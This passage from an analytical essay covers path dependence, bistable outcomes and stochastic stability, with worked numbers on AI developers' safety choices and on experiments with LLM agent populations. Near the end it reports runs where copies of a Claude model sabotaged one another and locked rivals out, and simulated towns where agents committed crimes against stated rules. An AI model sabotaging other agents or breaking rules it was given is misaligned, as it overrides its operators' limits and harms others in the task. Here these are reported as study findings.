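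Arthur's model is similarly sensitive. If 60% of arriving buyers are R-types instead of 50%, and a lead of five still decides the outcome, the random-walk formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A an 88% chance of winning. A market can also have strong feedback in both directions and still have only one possible outcome. In an urn that Page constructs, both colours have increasing returns, but brown always wins because brown balls arrive in ever larger batches.

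### Traders who change their forecasting rules

In asset markets, positive feedback can come from expectations. William Brock and Cars Hommes, in papers of 1997 and 1998, modelled traders who switch between forecasting rules according to how well each rule has paid. Say that trend followers expect the gap between the price and the asset's fundamental value to grow by a factor of 1.2, while fundamental traders expect it to vanish. Traders discount the future price by 1.1, the return on a safe investment. If n is the share of trend followers, the gap changes each period by a factor of

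n × 1.2/1.1

The gap grows only if more than 91.7% of traders follow the trend. With 95% it grows by 3.6% per period, and with 85% it shrinks by 7%.

Trend followers can reach such a large share because fundamental research costs money. When the price equals the fundamental value, both forecasts are equally good, so most traders use the free one. How many do so depends on the cost of the research multiplied by the traders' sensitivity to differences in profit. When that product exceeds 2.4, trend followers pass the critical share. A small gap between the price and the fundamental value then grows until following the trend loses enough money to send some traders back to research. The price settles either above or below the fundamental value, so the market has two stable prices. If traders are even more sensitive to profit differences, the price cycles instead of settling.

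One of the two stable outcomes can be a repeating price swing instead of a constant price. *Time-Varying Economic Dominance Through Bistable Dynamics* (He, Li and Wang, 2018) models a market in which some traders buy below the fundamental price and sell above it, while others buy whatever has risen over a look-back period. For one set of parameters, and look-back periods between about 2.89 and 3.92 units of time, both the fundamental price and a large, regular swing around it are stable. With a shorter look-back period only the fundamental price is stable, and with a longer one the fundamental price becomes unstable.

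The coexistence arises from limits on how much each group can trade. In the example, fundamental traders make up 20% of the market and momentum traders 80%. When the price difference is small, fundamental traders respond more strongly as a group, with a weight of 0.040 against 0.032, so they can bring the price back. When it is large, both groups hit their limits, 0.2 for fundamental traders and 0.8 for momentum traders, and the momentum traders dominate. When He and colleagues removed the limit on fundamental traders, the coexistence tended to disappear. It also disappeared when they tripled how strongly momentum traders respond. In that case, the constant price gave way to small swings at a look-back period of 0.81, and the swings grew as the period lengthened.

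The model shows why testing feedback only near the current state can mislead. A small push in this market dies out, which looks like proof of a single stable price, but a big enough push starts a swing that does not end by itself. In an example with two assets, starting values of 2 lead to the fundamental price and values of 20 lead to the swings. These values are logarithms of prices, so taken literally, 20 means a price 485 million times the fundamental one. The example proves that two outcomes can coexist, but it provides little evidence about how easily a real market would move from one to the other.

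He and colleagues then add noise, and the price moves back and forth between the two conditions, so this too is metastability. They report that correlations between US stocks fell by 35% on average after a well-known study of momentum strategies appeared in 1993. That fits the model's account of how such trading affects correlations, but it does not establish that real markets have two stable conditions.

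### When success makes an action less attractive

Negative feedback, where an action becomes less attractive as more others take it, normally removes the effect of the start. The simplest case is an urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, which Page calls the Balancing Process. If such an urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black, most draws are red, so most new balls are black, and by the time the urn holds 1,000 balls the red share is 50.4% on average. A Pólya urn with the same start would still be 90% red on average. Early draws in the balancing urn do affect what happens next, so a short record from it can look path dependent.

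Arthur's market behaves the same way when returns fall as adoption grows. His example is hydroelectric power, which becomes costlier as the good dam sites run out. If the private preference stays at 4.5 but each earlier user subtracts 1 from a technology's value, new R-type buyers choose B once A leads by five, because A has become too crowded. The lead can therefore never exceed five. After 1,000 buyers, each technology has between 49.7% and 50.3% of the market, whatever order the buyers arrived in.

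Congestion of this kind could arise among AI developers. If they all draw on the same few safety researchers, each company that expands its safety work raises the cost of that work for the others. Racing might also become less profitable for each company as more of them reach the frontier. These effects work against the positive feedback people usually have in mind, so the result depends on their combined strength. Rising costs could cancel out even strong pressure on a developer to match its rivals.

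Whether feedback is positive or negative also depends on which quantity one measures. Page describes an urn with four colours. Drawing red adds maroon and drawing maroon adds red, and green and brown work the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely on the next draw, so the feedback for each colour is negative. But if red and maroon count as one colour, and green and brown as another, the process is a Pólya urn, in which drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again and the final shares depend on chance. Similarly, two practices that each have falling returns can entrench each other. A company's spending on safety tests and on safety staff might be such a pair.

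### A checklist for a claimed mechanism

1. **Sign.** When the state variable rises a little, does the next actor become more likely to push it further up? Check this for the variable that the claim is about, and include costs that rise with crowding.

2. **Strength against noise.** Somewhere between the two supposed outcomes, a rise of one point in the share of actors taking an action must raise the share in the next round by more than one point. Compare the pull of other actors with the variation in their private reasons, and repeat the test far from the current state as well as near it. If the two outcomes fade as the group grows, noise is probably producing them.

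3. **Outside bias.** At an even split, which way do the actors lean, and how strongly? Without the help of a majority, a lean from 50% to 60% was enough to remove one of the two outcomes in the social-influence example. A law, a subsidy or a difference in cost could do the same.

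## How large a push changes the outcome, and how long an outcome lasts

A market can pass all three tests and still be insensitive to small differences. Suppose ten companies choose between safe and unsafe conduct in every period, and each chooses safety if at least four of the ten were safe in the period before, and unsafe conduct otherwise. One more safe company at the start then changes the outcome only if exactly three others are safe, because four are enough to make all ten safe and three are not. An industry with one safe company would need three more at the same time to change course. If nine were safe, five could become unsafe and the industry would still recover.

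This holds as long as everyone always makes the choice that benefits them most. If actors sometimes choose otherwise, enough of them doing so in the same period can move the group past the tipping point without an outside push. How long an outcome lasts then depends on how rarely that happens.

### Counting mistakes

Two papers set out the theory. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite group in which more successful strategies spread while random changes of strategy continue in every period. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled players who see only a sample of what others have done, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. "Mistake" has a broad meaning in this literature, and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, includes deliberate experiments and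 choices by newcomers who do not know the history.

Suppose each of the ten actors independently makes a mistake with probability 0.05 per period. Leaving the all-unsafe outcome takes at least four mistakes in one period. There are 210 ways to pick four actors out of ten, so the chance of exactly four mistakes is 210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶, or 0.00096. Including five or more mistakes brings it to 0.00103, about 1 in 1,000. Leaving the all-safe outcome takes at least seven mistakes in one period, which has a chance of about 1 in 12 million.

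The average wait before the group leaves an outcome is one divided by these chances. It changes with the probability of a mistake as follows:

| Chance of a mistake | All-unsafe lasts | All-safe lasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 970 periods | 12 million periods | 12,500 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods | 1.7 million |

Both outcomes last longer when mistakes are rarer, but the effect is much larger for the safe one. The chance of leaving the safe outcome is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the mistake probability, compared with the fourth power for the unsafe outcome. As the mistake probability approaches zero, so does the share of time the group spends in the unsafe outcome. Game theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if its share of time stays positive in this limit. For games with more than two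 outcomes, Young's method finds the path of least resistance from each outcome to every other, and then the outcome with the lowest overall resistance.

In theory, players tend to end up in the outcome that is harder to leave, which need not be the better one. Weidenholzer gives a game in which two players who both choose A earn 3 each and two who both choose B earn 4 each. If they choose differently, the A-player earns 2 and the B-player nothing. Everyone would prefer that all choose B. But against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, A earns 2.5 on average and B only 2, so game theorists call A risk dominant. A is the better choice once more than two fifths of the others choose it, so a large group needs fewer mistakes to switch from B to A than to switch back.

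If B stands for careful development, which pays off only when rivals are careful too, the theory predicts racing in the long run. The ten actors end up mostly safe because their threshold is four. With a threshold of seven, the figures in the table's two columns would be swapped.

### A hundred actors, and mistakes that come together

With 100 actors and the same tipping share, it takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave the all-unsafe outcome and 61 to leave the all-safe one. At a mistake probability of 0.05, the average wait is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ periods to leave all-unsafe and 1.8 × 10⁵² to leave all-safe. If a period lasted one second, the shorter wait would be about 37 million times the age of the universe. Although the safe outcome is stochastically stable, a group that starts unsafe will never reach it in practice.

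Weidenholzer notes that Mailath and colleagues were aware of this difficulty. Ellison (1993) states in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that, as a result, history largely determines what people do in a large population where anyone may meet anyone. Size has the opposite effect in Kirman's switching population, where crowds break up as the population grows.

These enormous numbers depend on actors making mistakes independently. Suppose that in one period out of 100, a shock such as a price war or a scandal hits all actors at once, and each then picks its conduct by coin toss. Lowering the mistake probability in ordinary periods to 0.0455 keeps the average at 0.05.

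| Mistakes | Actors | All-unsafe lasts | All-safe lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 970 periods | 12 million periods |
| Independent | 100 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ periods | 1.8 × 10⁵² periods |
| Shared shocks | 10 | 111 periods | 580 periods |
| Shared shocks | 100 | 102 periods | 5,700 periods |

Each actor makes mistakes as often as before, but almost every escape now happens during a shock. The unsafe outcome lasts about as long as the gap between shocks, whatever the size of the group. The safe outcome loses most of its advantage. Among ten actors, it now lasts about five times as long as the unsafe one, down from 12,500 times.

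Arguing for lock-in by multiplying each company's small probability of changing course assumes that the companies would act independently. That assumption needs justification, because companies that share investors, suppliers and customers have reasons to change course in the same month.

### What can reverse the prediction

The analysis so far assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Weidenholzer recounts an objection by Bergin and Lipman, who showed that the prediction can reverse if the chance of a mistake depends on the current state. In his example, 101 agents need 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant outcome and 60 to leave it. If each mistake towards that outcome has probability ε² and each mistake away from it has probability ε, then 40 mistakes towards it are as unlikely as 80 away from it. Leaving takes only 60, so the model now predicts the other outcome.

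Weidenholzer describes this as one group making mistakes twice as often, which understates the difference. If ε is 0.05, ε² is 0.0025, which is one-twentieth as large. Merely halving the probability of a mistake would not change which outcome prevails as noise approaches zero.

For the ten actors, the same assumption makes the unsafe outcome last 123 million periods on average and the safe one 12 million, so the group would spend 91% of its time in the unsafe outcome. Some asymmetry of this kind is plausible, because a company can skip a safety test at any time but needs months to build a testing team. The long-run prediction depends on how strong the asymmetry is among real companies, which is an empirical question.

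Attitudes to risk matter as well. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average payoff with

(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the uncertain payoff and E denotes the average. A positive β gives extra weight to good results and a negative β to bad ones. In Weidenholzer's game, their formula puts the share of A-players at which A starts to pay at 40% for β = 0, 71% for β = 1 and 11% for β = −1. The long-run prediction switches from A to B at a β of about 0.28. That is a fairly mild taste for risk: such an actor values a coin toss between 0 and 4 at about 2.5, when the average is 2.

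Boldness therefore helps here if the better outcome is the risky one to attempt. But these theorems are about stylised games, and anyone applying them would first have to establish which option is risky for a developer. Imitation can also favour the better outcome. Weidenholzer describes models in which players copy the highest earner instead of working out a best reply, and in several of them the group settles on the outcome with the higher payoff.

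A third option can matter even if nobody would want to choose it. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection by Kim and Wong by adding an option C to his game. C is always worse than both A and B for the player who chooses it, and it makes an A-player lose 2W and a B-player lose W. If ten actors all choose A and one switches to C, B becomes the better choice for the other nine when W is above 24. One mistake can then move the group to all-B, which would otherwise take six. C could be read as an accident that hurts careless companies twice as much as careful ones. Counting the companies that must change their minds would then greatly overstate how hard it is to stop racing.

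### Neighbours and small steps

The waits become much shorter if actors respond to a few neighbours instead of the whole group. Suppose 100 actors are in a ring and each responds only to the two beside it. If the tipping share is 40%, one safe neighbour out of two is enough to make safety worthwhile.

Suppose that everyone is unsafe, one actor turns safe by mistake, and actors then reconsider one at a time in random order. There is a one in three chance that the safe actor reconsiders before either neighbour and turns back. Otherwise a neighbour turns safe too, the two keep each other safe, and the actors next to them follow in turn until the whole ring is safe. A single mistake can therefore make everyone safe, which took 40 mistakes when everyone responded to the group average. With a mistake probability of 0.05, at least one of the 100 actors makes a mistake in 99.4% of periods.

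The safe ring is also hard to undo. An actor who lapses still has two safe neighbours and soon returns to safety. Any two safe actors side by side can restart the spread, so leaving the safe outcome takes at least 50 mistakes. Weidenholzer uses this kind of argument to explain Ellison's result. If each actor has k neighbours on either side, the wait for the risk-dominant outcome is of the order of 1/ε^k, however large the ring. Even if every mistake towards safety counted double, the comparison in the ring of 100 would be two mistakes against 50, so Bergin and Lipman's objection is much weaker in a large ring.

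Local interaction helps only the risk-dominant outcome to spread. If developers stayed safe only when at least 60% of their neighbours were safe, one safe neighbour out of two would be too few, and carelessness would spread round the ring from a single lapse. How fast developers' conduct can change therefore depends on whether they respond to the whole industry or to two or three close rivals. Responding to close rivals would speed a recovery if safety were risk-dominant, and a collapse if carelessness were.

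Change is also faster when it can happen in stages. Ellison (2000) showed this in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* for paths that pass through intermediate resting points. He measures an outcome by its radius, the fewest mistakes that can lead out of its basin, and its coradius, the fewest that are always enough to reach it from anywhere else. An outcome whose radius exceeds its coradius is the long-run prediction. For the ten actors, all-safe has a radius of seven and a coradius of four, so it meets this condition. Ellison's modified coradius adjusts for resting points along the way.

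Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's illustration of a mouse that evolves into a bat by first growing a flap of skin, which happens much sooner if a mouse with only the flap can survive. Similarly, a resting point at two safe actors would let the ten-actor group change in two steps of two simultaneous mistakes each, instead of one step of four. Two or more mistakes occur together about once in 12 periods, and four or more about once in 970. A safety standard that two companies could profitably keep on their own might serve as such a resting point.

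*Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025) uses simulations to show how noise and interactions between neighbours can remove a stable outcome that the equations predict. The simulations placed 5,000 players on a network, where they interacted in pairs and in threes, and payoffs fell in any interaction where fewer than two players cooperated. For one set of payoffs, the equations give two stable outcomes for any mix of pairs and threes. The paper's formula puts the tipping point at 12.5% cooperators when all interactions are in pairs, and at 5.3% when all are in threes. In the simulations, however, only cooperation remained stable once interactions in threes were common enough.

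Only about two players per round changed strategy at random, so simultaneous random changes are very unlikely to have produced the roughly 260 cooperators that the equations require. Chen and colleagues point instead to players who sometimes copy a less successful neighbour, and to cooperators who protect one another by forming clusters. The equations leave out both effects because they assume that every player meets every other player.

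### The height of the barrier

When the state changes continuously, a formula from physics takes the place of counting. Picture a ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. The slope pulls the ball towards the bottom of its valley, while random kicks move it about. The average time before it crosses into the other valley is approximately

τ ≈ 2π / √(V″(m) × |V″(b)|) × exp(ΔV / D)

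V is the height of the landscape, m is the bottom of the valley and b is the top of the ridge. V″ is the curvature at those points, and ΔV is the rise in V from m to b. D is the strength of the noise, defined so that the random changes have a variance of 2D per unit of time. This is Kramers' formula, and it is accurate when D is much smaller than ΔV.

How long an outcome lasts depends mostly on the factor exp(ΔV/D) and far less on the curvatures. Doubling the barrier ΔV or halving the noise D squares this factor.

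The equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a) can be written as a landscape of this kind. With a = 0.4, the barrier is 0.0085 high on the unsafe side and 0.0252 on the safe side. Adding noise of constant strength (and reading x as an index of conduct that may stray slightly below 0 or above 1) gives these average waits:

| Noise D | Unsafe outcome lasts | Safe outcome lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 1,400 units of time | about 4.9 million |
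| 0.001 | about 100,000 | about 1.5 trillion |

Without noise, a share starting at 0.39 falls below 0.01 in about 24 time units, so even the shortest of these waits is much longer than the time the system takes to settle. Lowering the barrier, instead of pushing the state across it, can also greatly shorten the wait to escape the unsafe outcome. With D at 0.001, moving the tipping point from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts that wait from about 100,000 time units to about 1,100.

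Counting the mistakes needed to leave an outcome is a version of the same calculation. Mohammadi and colleagues write the chance of a mistake as exp(−1/η), where η is the noise level. Four mistakes then have a probability on the order of exp(−4/η) and seven on the order of exp(−7/η), so the number of mistakes corresponds to the barrier's height. They also study a rule under which mistakes that give up more payoff are rarer. Under that rule, two outcomes that take the same number of mistakes to leave can differ greatly in how long they last.

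### The same start over ten years and a thousand

The theory supports two conclusions that seem contradictory but apply over different time spans. In the earlier example, ten actors make independent mistakes with probability 0.05, and here each period is one month.

| Time since the start | Chance of being unsafe after an unsafe start | Chance after a safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 88% | about 0.001% |
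| 100 years | 29% | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | about 0.008% | about 0.008% |

The group's starting point almost entirely determines how it behaves over ten years, but after a thousand years nobody could tell from its behavior how it had started. Weidenholzer calls an outcome "medium-run-stable" if it lasts for a while but is not the long-run prediction. For companies deciding how to develop a technology over the next decade, the medium run may be the only period that matters.

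Even if the average wait for an escape from the unsafe outcome is 970 months, or 81 years, there is a 12% chance that one comes within the first ten years, because the chance of an escape is the same every month. These figures assume that the actors reconsider once a month. If they reconsidered every day, the average wait would be under three years, and an unsafe start would have about a 2% chance of lasting ten years. A claim of lock-in therefore needs an estimate of how often companies revisit their safety policies, which payoffs alone do not provide.

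### Equilibrium selection risk in AI deployment

Trivedi and colleagues apply these ideas to the deployment of AI systems in their June 2026 paper. They treat people, institutions and AI systems as players who keep adapting to one another, so that deploying a powerful system can move the whole arrangement from one basin of attraction to another. The "equilibrium selection risk" of a deployment is the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one, so it is positive when things get worse. (The printed formula subtracts the old welfare from itself, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

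Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned system can tip a society into a worse arrangement through the responses it provokes. The theory of games with several equilibria supports this as a possibility. This risk is separate from the risk that a system pursues the wrong goals.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure welfare, and the choice can change whether the risk is positive or negative. Trivedi and colleagues mention both the sum of everyone's payoffs and the payoff of the worst-off party. If a deployment changes three parties' payoffs from 5, 5 and 5 to 9, 9 and 1, the sum rises from 15 to 19, so the risk is −4. The worst-off party's payoff falls from 5 to 1, so the risk by that measure is +4.

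They also describe deployment as an intervention that changes the payoffs, which differs from a push across a fixed tipping point. If a new system makes the old arrangement unprofitable for everyone, the old equilibrium disappears, and the outcome no longer depends on small differences in timing or interface design. These details can decide the outcome only when both equilibria remain after the deployment and the market is near the boundary between them.

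Trivedi and colleagues cite Ellison's work to argue that reaching the stochastically stable outcome can take a time exponential in the size of the population, and that a harmful arrangement may persist in the meantime. This is correct for some kinds of adaptation, but others can be much faster, as on the ring. They do not establish which kind describes AI deployment.

This part of the paper is theoretical. It doesn't estimate the size of a basin, how often the parties depart from their best replies, or how long it would take to leave any real arrangement. The paper's evidence about deployed technology concerns adaptation, such as weaker mental maps among people who rely on GPS. The argument requires adaptation, but adaptation also occurs in systems with only one stable outcome.

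Some of the missing numbers could come from the "dynamic evaluations" that Trivedi and colleagues propose, in which the other parties adapt to the AI system during the test. Researchers could start the same population from many mixtures of conduct, record which outcome each run reaches, then continue the runs to see how often the outcome changes.

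## What repeated experiments with people and AI agents show

To test for path dependence, researchers need many runs of the same population under the same conditions. They also need a comparison group whose members cannot influence one another, because groups differ by chance even when everyone decides alone. Suppose a song would get 3% of all downloads if nobody knew what others had chosen. Between two such groups that each make 800 downloads, the song's share will differ by about 0.7 percentage points on average. Only variation beyond that suggests that early choices shaped later ones.

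### Eight music markets with the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used this design on a music website. The 14,341 participants, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

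The experiment ran twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share across all pairs of worlds. A song with shares of 2%, 4% and 9% in three worlds would score 4.7 percentage points. They averaged the scores of the 48 songs. As a baseline, they split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves the same way.

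In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the songs' shares varied more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Part of that increase may come from a change in the participants, who were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The comparison within each experiment avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not.

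A song's quality limited how much early chance events could affect its success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable popularity ranks. If careful development gave any company that tried it a large advantage, early chance events among developers would probably matter less too.

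The music markets resemble a Pólya urn more than a bistable system, since the songs ended with many different shares instead of falling into two groups. Salganik and colleagues report that their measures had become fairly stable by the end and that more participants would probably not have changed them much. Some of that stability arises because each further download changes the shares less, as each new ball does in the urn. A stronger test of stability would be to show participants different download counts halfway through and see whether the old ranking returned.

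### Seven groups forecasting one price

People can also influence one another without seeing anybody else's choice. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolution of market heuristics*, describe an experiment from 2005 in which groups of six people forecast the price of a share for 51 periods. The more accurate their forecasts, the more they earned. The forecasts also determined the price, approximately by this rule:

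price = (average forecast + 3 + shock) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, and the shock is a small random number. Ignoring the shock, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60, since (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. The full rule also includes a few computer traders who always forecast 60. All seven groups received the same shocks, so the differences between them came from the participants.

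In two groups, the price moved slowly towards 60 and stayed near it. In two others, it swung around 60 by a nearly constant amount, and in two more, the swings were wide at first and then shrank. The seventh group was hard to classify, possibly because a participant made a typing error.

The price rule passes on 95% of any change in the average forecast, so what happens next depends on how people forecast. If everyone expects the last price change to continue at 0.4 times its size, the price approaches 60 and eventually closes about 8% of the remaining gap per period. If everyone expects 1.3 times the last change, the price swings around 60 and the swings widen by 11% per period. (Both figures leave out the shocks and the computer traders.)

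Anufriev and Hommes simulated participants who switch between four such rules according to how accurate each has been. They reproduced all three patterns by changing only the first two prices and the share of participants who began with each rule, which shows path dependence in the model. However, they chose these starting values by trial and error to match the groups, so the simulation cannot establish that different starting values caused the differences between the real groups.

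The three patterns are at most two lasting outcomes, because the groups that calmed down were heading for the same price as those that approached it slowly. The constant swings may also be temporary. One of the four rules starts halfway between the latest price and the long-run average, then adds the latest price change. If everyone used it and the average was 60, the swings would shrink by 2.4% per period and would still be 30% of their original size after 50 periods. With shocks that keep renewing the swings, 51 periods are too few to tell whether they would slowly fade or last.

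Each group also had different people, so these were not repeated runs of one population. In a useful control, participants would forecast a recorded price that their forecasts could not affect. Two of the seven groups showed constant swings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 71% for how often this happens.

### Naming conventions among AI agents

Researchers can repeatedly restart a language model from exactly the same state, which they cannot do with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent has a memory of its last five turns and is not told that it belongs to a group.

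Every group settled on a common name, although no agent was trying to create one. This also happened in groups of up to 200 agents and in groups choosing from all 26 letters of the alphabet. To see which name groups would choose, Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the agents only two letters, Q and M, and repeated the game 40 times with each of four models. Agents with empty memories picked the two letters about equally often, but most groups strongly favoured M.

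The preference for M came from how agents react to a mixed history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By their third turn, agents chose M 56% of the time on average, and successful matches on M then spread it further. Flint Ashery and colleagues call such a preference collective bias, since testing a single agent at the start would not reveal it.

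They also tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and adding committed agents who always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest of the group.

| Model | Runs ending in M / in Q | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 5 (group of 24) | 5 (group of 24) |
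| Llama 2 70B | 36 / 4 | 11 (group of 24) | 16 (group of 24) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 / 0 | 1 (group of 48) | 6 (group of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 / 0 | 0 (group of 24) | 10 (group of 24) |

The thresholds for the AI models range from 2% to 67% of the group, excluding the zero, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. The 2% figure comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three turns instead of five. For most of the models, the threshold also depends on a 30-round limit, and a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

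Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 groups that started with empty memories always ended in M, but for different reasons. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even when they started in full agreement on it and had no committed agents, so Q was not a stable outcome for them. Llama 3 groups that started on Q kept to it when left alone, so both M and Q were stable. A system can therefore be bistable and still give the same result in every run from a given start.

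The Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs most closely resemble the stock market of Steinbacher and colleagues, because the agents are identical, every run starts the same way, and both endings occur often. The 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of a bias towards M, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Early chance has less influence on which convention a group adopts as the group grows. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model is to choose each of two words after every possible memory, then simulated agents that follow these probabilities. The simulations took little computation, so each combination of model and word pair could be run 1,000 times. In one example with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63% of the runs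 in the smallest groups shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew.

In small groups, a few lucky early matches can put one word into most agents' memories. In large groups, such luck averages out, and the group follows its average tendency. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for one word pair with Llama 3.1, to around 10,000, for another pair with a Qwen model.

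Flint and colleagues also worked out how an infinitely large group would behave. For most combinations, either agreement on the favoured word was the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word was stable. Where both were stable, large groups still always settled on the favoured word, because they started with empty memories and that starting point lies in the favoured word's basin of attraction. The one-variable model in the first section behaves the same way.

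### Starting from different majorities

Looking for a second stable outcome in a larger group requires varying the starting point. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) varied the initial majority in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using 50 agents that each support one of two opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of the others' opinions and states which opinion it supports. Agents have no memory and gain nothing from agreeing. The researchers ran the simulation 25 times from each of seven starting majorities.

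When 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B model started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, the majority always ended up favoring self-identification. When only 15 agents favored self-identification at the start, some runs ended with that opinion and others with biological sex classification. When only five did, nearly every run ended with biological sex classification. In a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, renewable energy won from every starting split. The gender question also had only one outcome when the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

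One formula fits almost all the agents' choices. The chance that an agent supports the first opinion is

½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where m is the current majority on a scale from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the agent follows it, and h is the agent's own preference. This is the model of choice under social influence described earlier, with the strength of social influence set to 1. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore measure both quantities one agent at a time and predict which groups would have two stable outcomes. They tested the prediction on 20 opinion pairs for each of nine models by starting groups with a large majority against their preference, and the predicted boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that did not.

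Their formula also gives how strongly agents must favour one opinion to rule out the second outcome. At β = 1.5, a group can have two outcomes only if agents who see an even split choose their favoured opinion less than about 60% of the time. The limit is 74% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 3. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models tend to follow the majority more closely, which would make two outcomes more common.

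They also added agents that never change their opinion and later removed them. On the gender question, the group switched sides after 35 of these agents joined the 50 ordinary ones, and it did not switch back after they were removed. On an energy question, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. The lasting switch on the gender question is hysteresis, and it is a stronger result than those from committed minorities in the naming game, because there the pressure to change continued.

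The researchers also ran a less convincing test, in which they gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents. They allowed 50 steps after each change before measuring. If a step means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the agents would not have reconsidered by then. A group with only one stable outcome would also lag behind the changes if it adjusted slowly.

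De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it chooses when it starts evenly split. This definition is relative to the group's own tendencies, so it applies to a preference for dogs over cats as much as to a safety rule. The experiment shows that a majority can hold agents to an opinion they would otherwise reject, but the agents don't have to act on that opinion or give anything up for it.

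### Repeated conflicts between copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents can take actions that harm one another. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, and each run lasted four hours.

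The agents soon assumed sabotage and began to sabotage one another. In some runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or they all agreed on a truce. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Repeating the experiment let Anthropic separate the effect of the model from the variation between runs of the same model. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force but later undid the lockout, and the conflict ended in a truce. If Anthropic had stopped these runs at the lockout, it would have counted them as victories by force.

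Anthropic also found that copies of one model often make the same choice at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all switched to betrayal together. Copies of one model are therefore unlikely to make mistakes independently, which can greatly shorten how long an outcome lasts.

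### Emergence World ran each world once

Emergence World drew wide attention in May 2026 as a case of identical societies that went different ways. Fortune (2026) describes its maker, Emergence AI, as a start-up that sells AI to businesses. The company placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days, with rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. Copeland, in *What can five chaotic virtual societies teach us about AI procurement risk?*, gives the number of crimes and deaths:

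| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five parallel worlds with the same roles and starting conditions, "varying only the underlying foundation model". *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later paper that builds on the simulation, likewise describes one world for each model and one mixed world, and no world ran twice.

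The differences therefore suggest an effect of the model, which is a parameter, rather than of a small early event. The size of that effect is uncertain because each town was run only once. A second Grok town might have survived, and a second Claude town might have had crimes. Running the Claude town 20 times would show whether the same population can end in different ways.

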